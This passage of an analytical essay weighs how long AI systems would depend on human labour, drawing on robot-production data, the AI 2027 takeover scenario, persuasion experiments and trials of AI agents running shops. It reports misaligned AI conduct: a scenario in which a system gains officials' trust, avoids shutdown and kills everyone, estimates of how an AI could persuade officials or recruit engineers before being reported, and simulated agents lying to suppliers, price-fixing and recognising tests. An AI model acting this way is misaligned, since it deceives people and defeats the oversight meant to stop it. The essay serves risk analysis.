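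Lee points out that robots can dance but struggle to pick something up without crushing it. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hands, and she thinks intelligence was also the main limit on self-driving cars. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that human operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do skilled work under good control, which gives Cotra's view some support. But the operators chose jobs that suited their manipulators, and people with ordinary hands could usually do the rest. Lee himself thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had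 fitted machines with bigger knobs.

Lee puts at least as much weight on repair. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days. He once visited the company Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere. Six years later that had not happened, although he could not name any technical breakthrough they had needed.

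Chip plants raise a different problem, because much of what their workers know is not in any manual. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems may be able to work out the rest by reading and experimenting, though badly at first. Lee replies that replacing the workers might save only their wages, since the plants might not run much faster without them. Cotra expects a larger gain because chip makers cannot expand fast enough to meet demand, partly because they lack trained people.

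AI systems would struggle most in Lee's thought experiment if the knowledge disappeared overnight. Systems that had spent ten years helping to run the plants would have records of most faults and their fixes. They also might not need to copy today's industry, which has developed to make chips cheaply rather than simply. For example, electron beams can draw very fine patterns with much simpler equipment than ASML's, but too slowly for manufacturers to use them in mass production. AI systems with no human competitors might accept the slower speed. They would still need to run thousands of other processes, including those that make the equipment.

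### How many people would be left

Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot that cannot walk. This is often cheaper than using a humanoid robot that could in principle do the whole job. The remaining human tasks would be scattered across many places. Somebody would have to be at the mine in Chile that supplies a factory's ore, and other people would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables.

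Cotra asks whether an AI population might get by with a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras and followed instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra imagines millions of robots, with only thousands of people doing what the robots can't. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people.

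Work scattered across many sites can require many people even when each site needs only a few. Staffing one job around the clock takes about 4.2 people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works 40. One such job at each of 1,000 sites would take 4,200 people, and ten at each of 100,000 mines, ports, substations and factories would take 4.2 million. Even if machines did nearly all the work at every site, the total would stay high until many sites needed nobody.

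Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it needs, because the risk depends on that number. A system that needed a few hundred people could perhaps coerce or recruit them, while one that needed tens of millions would have to keep a large part of the economy working. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, how much they cost, and how easily they can be repaired. He would take rapid growth in their number as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre.

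The two forecasters' estimates, 10 years and 50, differ because they make different judgements about hands, repair and know-how. Neither derives those judgements from a model or from a record of similar events. No earlier technology has made human labour unnecessary across a whole economy, so forecasters have no past success rate to use. Forecasts like these cannot establish when self-sufficiency will happen, or even that it will. They are useful because they identify what would have to change first, and people can measure some of those things every year.

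### Counting humanoid robots

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots a year and an AI-run economy would need them to make 100 million. Output would have to grow 10,000-fold, or a little over 13 doublings. That would take about 13 years if output doubles once a year, and under 7 if it doubles twice. Lee also allows 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to at least 100 million useful robots, but he does not think today's robots count as a working prototype. He and Cotra therefore differ less about the speed of growth than about whether it has started.

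The figure of 10,000 is now too low. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and forecasts that they would pass 50,000 by the end of the year. A later Counterpoint count, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026), puts shipments in the third quarter alone at more than 16,000. Output would have to double about 11 times to grow from 50,000 a year to 100 million, which would take 11 years at one doubling a year or five and a half at two.

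Other counts differ. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 for the first half of the year, while Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone above 40,000. This difference matters much less than the growth rate, since a factor-of-two error changes the answer by only one doubling. TechNode also gives forecasts of 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and 500,000 by 2030. That is about three doublings in four years, and at the same pace output would reach 100 million around 2040.

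These figures count machines, whether or not they do useful work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, research or producing training data. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics, which together amount to about 4,000 robots. Denain and Rivière warn that the growth rate is probably anomalous, both for this reason and because small numbers are easy to double.

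Denain and Rivière also found that the first part to run out would be the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six gearboxes of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Suppliers can expand, and a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, they think that making 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume ordinary human managers and workers throughout. Factories making 10 million robots a year would need roughly 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

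The number of robots factories must make each year depends on how long each robot lasts. If each lasts ten years, factories need to make only 10 million a year to keep 100 million at work, which is fewer than eight doublings from 50,000. If each lasts one year, they need to make the full 100 million. If elbows wear out in a week, as Lee worries, that would add several years to either forecast.

### Robots that build more robots

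Growth could speed up once robots make robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then take over from the workers and copy themselves about once a year. Finally, very small machines copy themselves in days or weeks. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the natural resources that might limit it.

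Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure for robot factories by another method. The starting point was the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaced human workers with robots and computers, then calculated the fastest such an economy could grow if it reinvested its output. It could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Even if the robots and chips cost ten times as much, the result would hardly change.

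Most of this speed comes from reinvestment. Suppose machines worth 100 produce 80 a year after material costs and lose 10 a year to wear. If people consume four fifths of the output, 16 is left for new machines and the stock grows by 6, so it takes about 12 years to double. If all the output goes into new machines, the stock grows by 70 and doubles in about 16 months. Reinvesting that much makes no sense today because nobody would be available to work in the extra factories, but robots would remove that limit.

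Binder does not expect the whole economy to double in the first year. Starting from today's factories, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would rise to tens of millions within a few years. Minerals would not run short soon, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output, but cheap oil would. Switching to other energy would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years.

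Kokotajlo and Lifland give a cruder estimate in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. They estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory probably weighs well under a million tons and produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it makes more than its own weight in complicated machinery annually. But the factory buys its steel, chips and presses, and making a ton of cars is not equivalent to building a ton of factory. Binder's tables are better evidence because they include those purchases.

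Both estimates describe what would happen once robots could do the necessary work. Binder assumes AI that can do any job a human can do remotely, and argues that it could also control robots. Lee questions whether and when robots could replace people in practice, so a one-year doubling time would not refute him.

AI systems could also produce fast growth while still depending on people. Binder considers what would happen if one task in 20 resisted automation. People freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer about growth, but self-sufficiency requires automating the last 5 per cent of tasks too. An economy 20 times larger would still stop if the people doing those tasks stopped, and *θ* could still be zero. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then, but gives no separate evidence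 for this. Forethought's first stage would also increase output tenfold through human labour.

### Inventions that would still need a laboratory

An AI system might avoid many of these problems by inventing something better than robots. By late 2026, AI systems had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so a mathematical discovery may need no physical work beyond running the computer. But most inventions that could replace people's labour have to work in the physical world, and people or machines have to build and test them.

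Protein design shows why laboratory tests are hard to do without. Suppose an AI system designs proteins to attach to particular molecules, and one design in ten works. A laboratory would have to test ten designs on average to find one that works, or 29 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Suppose a new device needs ten different proteins. If a laboratory can test them separately, it should need about 100 tests. If the designer has to get all ten right without any tests, the chance of success is one in ten billion. A better designer would improve those odds greatly, but attaching to a molecule is also much simpler than building copies of oneself.

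Cotra thinks small, partly biological machines that can copy themselves might make AI systems self-sufficient before robots do. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce such machines. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests an intermediate step. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain, and an insect rebuilds its body during metamorphosis. Engineered creatures might therefore multiply quickly, merge into larger biological robots and build ordinary factories and mines.

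Living things show that machines can copy themselves in days from common materials. However, flies live on food that other organisms have grown, and no known organism builds a factory or makes a computer chip. Lee compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build an aeroplane that outperforms birds in many respects but are nowhere near making a bird that lands on a branch and runs on seeds. He accepts that enough clever AI systems would probably find a solution eventually, but thinks it could take a new kind of technology and decades of development. Cotra doubts that anyone can justify calling a quick discovery very unlikely.

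Much depends on how many rounds of testing a self-copying machine would need, which neither of them estimates. People currently own the laboratories and supply the materials, so they could refuse an order or notice something odd about it. They would have this leverage only while the machine was being developed. Its development would also barely show up in the statistics that Lee wants to watch, because the number of humanoid robots might stay low until the machine worked.

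### Control while people still do the work

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical jobs. The East India Company similarly ruled Bengal through soldiers and tax officials who were mostly Indian.

*AI 2027* gives a detailed example, in a scenario written by repeatedly asking "what would happen next". In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI system gains the trust of the United States government, which wants to industrialise quickly and keep ahead of China. Officials give the system more and more responsibility because it does the work well. By the time some people object, the government relies on it too heavily to shut it down. People then build the robots that the system needs. Once there are enough robots, the system kills everyone with a biological weapon.

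Until that last step, the system gets nearly everything through integration, because the early robot economy relies on human mines and on shipments from human factories. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes that the system prioritizes reliability over speed. People still have greater physical capabilities, including nuclear weapons, and the system loses little by waiting a few more years. This is the patience Thompson describes, but the result is different. A patient system treats people well while it needs them, but it can also use the time to end its dependence on them.

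The scenario depends on officials continuing to defer to the system. That would take a good deal of persuasion, though the AI is mostly encouraging them to do what they already want. The workers might need less persuading, since a technician can repair a power line without approving of the data centre it supplies. Tens of millions of people could keep an AI system running by continuing to do their current jobs.

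A system without a government behind it could try to hire or recruit people itself. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that this would not require superintelligence. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first AI with roughly human abilities could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. These copies could make money online and ask human allies to rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the operation hard for the authorities to recognise. Karnofsky concedes that the ability to switch off servers would hinder the AI systems, but expects a large enough population of them to find a way round it. The number of copies is weak evidence for this, because even a hundred million copies would depend on the same power lines if they ran in a few data centres.

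*AI 2027* is also just one of many possible paths. Its authors say it was close to what they considered the most likely course of events, but their median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2035, mostly later than in the story. Detail makes a scenario easier to examine but less likely to come true as written. If five steps each have an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is only 33 per cent. The scenario can still show that nothing in the technology requires AI systems to become self-sufficient before they take control.

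The system would need to do without people only at the end, when it kills them. If Lee is right that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away, the system would have to keep a great many people alive and working until then, but it could be the one giving them instructions.

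## Experiments on how far AI can persuade people

An AI system that relied on people for decades would have to keep them from stopping it. Many technicians might keep working for their wages, but the system would also have to persuade the officials, engineers and investors who could cut off its power or money. Researchers have tested how well current AI systems persuade people, mostly on political questions.

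In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a written conversation with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group chats about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points.

### The effect of one conversation

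In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged about nine minutes. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, and xAI's Grok-3 moved it by 9.1. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, about 3 points less than a conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

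Opinions of presidential candidates changed much less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements usually achieve, and about a third of the change remained a month later. When Lin's group ran a similar test in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was above 10 points, perhaps because fewer people had firm views on it. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which people outside an experiment often would not know.

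An average effect does not show how many people changed sides. If 1,000 people move an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale, each may have moved 10 points, or 100 may have gone from 0 to 100 while the other 900 did not move. For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition, an effect of 10 percentage points means that 100 more people in every 1,000 sign.

### What makes a model more persuasive

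Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Effect without the change, in points | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
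| Giving the model personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developers without the largest models can therefore also build persuasive AI.

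Model size affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. If the trend continued, a model trained with 10,000 times as much computing power as the leading models of early 2025 would be only about 6 points more persuasive. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 added 3.5 points without making the model larger. However, the models in the study all persuaded people in much the same way, so the trend is weak evidence about a superintelligence that might find a better way.

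The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent for the average chatbot in the study.

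The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and Lin's, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that made as many claims without the errors might therefore be just as persuasive and much harder to catch out.

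Studies disagree about whether personal information makes AI more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, education, employment, ethnicity and politics. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than humans in 64.4 per cent of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the information, it did no better than the human debaters, according to Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*.

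In the much larger study by Hackenburg's group, no way of using personal information added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These studies used fairly basic facts about people and their stated opinions. An AI assistant that had read someone's email for years would know far more about them, but none of these experiments tested such an assistant.

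### AI against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled early studies comparing AI and human persuaders. It found no overall difference in persuasiveness, though the results varied with the model, the type of conversation and the subject.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion with money at stake, which might make people argue better and listen more carefully. They paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Some took it alone, and the rest chatted with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for persuading them. The persuaders argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent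 of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for the human persuaders. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not reliably more persuasive than humans overall.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. This fell to 55.1 per cent when Claude deceptively argued for the wrong answer, and to 62.4 per cent when a human did.

Claude's lead over humans was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly 1 point with each further question. People who had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time afterwards, instead of 72.6. Rejecting a human's false argument made almost no difference. This is encouraging, because a system that depended on the same officials for years would have to persuade them many times. But the researchers had Claude mislead people on randomly chosen questions. A system with its own goals could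 give honest advice for years and lie only when the stakes were high.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger opponents. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

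| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the human group.

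The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. An AI system posing as a human colleague in a live chat would have to slow down in the same way to avoid suspicion, but it could still match some of the world's best debaters in thousands of conversations at once.

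Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. An AI system would therefore have to keep talking to people if it needed their lasting support, but not if it needed only a single signature.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to get them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

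The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, adding 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. The many experiments that measure only opinions are therefore a poor guide to whether an AI system could get people to act. They may also be a poor guide to which people the system would approach, since it might more easily persuade those who already partly agree to act.

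Chatbots can also get people to give money. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised an extra £213 per 1,000 people, and the canvassers raised an extra £66. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. Signing a petition and giving away a small bonus are real actions, but people have far less to lose by doing them than by breaking a bank's rules.

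In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about policy, money and health decisions. The conversations were with people in Britain, the United States and India, as part of a study of 10,101 participants. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as exploiting biases in people's reasoning. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that varied between topics and countries. But using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make the model more successful, so a monitor that counted them could miss the most influential conversations.

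### Hidden persuasion in ordinary use

The participants in these studies had agreed to talk about a subject the researchers chose, usually for pay. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Its researchers built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

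Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. Velez and colleagues also estimated how people would have voted on a payment of $1,500 a month. Hidden persuasion would have changed about 10 votes in 1,000, a result that could easily be due to chance, while the open conversation would have changed about 210.

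The assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mention the policy. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw a mention. This explains only part of the difference. Even if the effect came entirely from the 60 per cent who saw one, it was about 0.08 points per person, a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. The assistant was instructed to mention the policy only in passing, and it did so in two or three conversations per person on average.

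The comparison also favours the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards. If 40 per cent of the conversation's effect lasted a month, as in the 2025 study of GPT-4o, the remaining 0.2 points would still be about four times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

Velez and colleagues conclude that surveys probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a company would have to persuade people openly, and regulators and customers could more easily resist that. This is good evidence about the general public. It is less reassuring about officials who ask an AI system for advice on a decision it is trying to influence, because by asking they give it a chance to persuade them.

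### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People can also become attached to a model that nobody has told to persuade them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested online, some under the slogan "#keep4o", and some said they had lost a friend. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it within a week.

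On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was still hundreds of thousands of people. Users campaigned again to keep the model, but OpenAI removed it on the planned date.

The first campaign therefore only delayed the company's decision by about six months. Users had leverage because they could cancel their subscriptions, but they had less once most had moved to newer models. Some protested because they were attached to GPT-4o, while others preferred its writing or had built their work around it, and many disliked GPT-5. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o planned or organised the protests.

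OpenAI was deciding which products to sell, and keeping an old one cost it fairly little. It might have resisted the same pressure if it had believed the model was dangerous. But a system with the goal of staying in use could deliberately encourage this kind of loyalty, and six months might be enough for a fast-acting system to make itself harder to remove.

### Winning over an institution

None of these experiments tested persuasion on ministers, company boards or bank compliance staff, who check that payments follow the law. Such people usually consult others before they decide, and often have to follow written procedures. The participants mostly decided alone, right after hearing from one persuader.

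Suppose a payment needs approval from three officials who all oppose it. Suppose also that an AI system has a 48 per cent chance of persuading each one, the rate for opponents in the study of expert persuaders. If their decisions are independent, it persuades all three only 11 per cent of the time. With five officials, the chance is about 2.5 per cent. In practice the officials would influence one another. A respected colleague whom the AI had persuaded might persuade the others, or one sceptic might talk the others out of it.

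Procedures also give people a reason to check claims. Participants in that study were very bad at noticing false ones. Whether they thought a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. But compliance staff can ask for documents. If 30 per cent of a chatbot's claims are inaccurate, someone who checks five at random has about an 83 per cent chance of finding an error. A system that had to pass such checks would need to be more accurate than the most persuasive chatbots of 2025.

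On the other hand, an AI system may not need to persuade a whole institution. One engineer with the right password might be enough. If each engineer has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to help, a system that approaches 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one helper. But suppose each engineer also has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise ignores it. The system then finds a helper before anyone reports it at most about one time in six, however many engineers it approaches. Its chances therefore depend on how often people report such approaches and whether anyone acts on the reports, as well as on how persuasive it is. It could improve them by starting with people who already sympathise with it, or by offering money instead of arguments.

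Small effects on many people could matter too. Moving one voter in 100 would change the result of a close election, and the AI system would not have to convince any particular official. But rival campaigns could also use AI, and their efforts might partly cancel out. Even a government that owed its election to an AI system would face courts, civil servants and opponents.

The protection institutions offer also depends on their members judging independently. If the three officials ask the same AI system for advice, one misleading answer can persuade all of them. If the compliance staff use that system to check the documents, the system is checking its own claims.

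## Trials of AI agents that earn, spend and hire

An AI system that fails to persuade people might pay them instead. It would need money, a way to spend it and somebody willing to deal with an AI. Since 2025, developers have given AI agents small businesses to run, partly to find out how well they run them.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as little more than a fridge with an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shop for an hourly fee. It also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so the agent was not buying from independent suppliers.

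Claudius lost money. It was good at finding unusual products, but when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and at one point it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

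Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up with the same title, covers a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep records on customers and collect payment before placing an order. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the second agent approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A simple requirement to research prices and delivery times before quoting them helped Claudius more.

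The agents remained easy to mislead and ignorant of the law. An employee stopped them from agreeing on a price for onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

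People also did a lot of the work. They stocked the shelves and helped the agents out of disputes. They checked every purchase, because Anthropic did not let Claudius make payments itself. The second phase shows that an agent could manage a small shop profitably with human help, but not that it could run one alone.

### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which makes it possible to compare models under the same conditions. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

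Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both how much the models made and what some of them cost to run:

| Model | Average final balance | Cost of running the model | Gain after that cost and the initial $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

A generally stronger model does not always do better. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, ranked only 12th in a vending-machine test in November 2026. The model recognised that it was being tested and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps. It also bargained weakly and missed bulk discounts by placing small orders. Its score may therefore understate what it could do in a real business.

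Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. This figure is a calculation, not a human player's score. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that amount. The best score has risen by about $822 a month and, at that rate, would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000.

Several models made money partly by breaking the rules of ordinary trade. Claude Opus 5.5 quoted a new supplier prices about 21% below what it had really paid and claimed they were its old distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing agreement in all six of its games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, planned to gain bargaining leverage over a competitor by making it a dependent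 wholesale customer, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

A simulated supplier cannot sue, so these models risked little by cheating. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation, and it might behave differently with real ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score and Andon Labs never caught it lying, so dishonesty was not necessary for success. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it each time, although its predecessor had joined in price-fixing. An agent can therefore be good at trading without reliably obeying the rules of trade, and how reliably it obeys them can change from one model to the next.

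### Whether an agent can run a profitable vending machine

In January 2026 Cotra gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of useful mental work that Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet do. She must have meant a real machine, because Opus 4.5 had already made several thousand dollars in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents running real machines had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

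By June 2026, Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, was saying of the vending machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this and a test that went less smoothly, in which about 25 journalists asked a similar agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent refused to buy firearms and was not fooled by a forged letter on hotel paper. But it lost track of orders when many arrived at once, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before.

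Petersson sells this technology, and the machine he described serves people who work for an AI company. Still, his account and the second phase of Project Vend are reasonable evidence that Cotra's example is out of date for an office vending machine that people fill. Her explanation in Planned Obsolescence, that agents lag behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, has held up better. Andon Labs' larger businesses have had trouble with both.

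### A shop and a café

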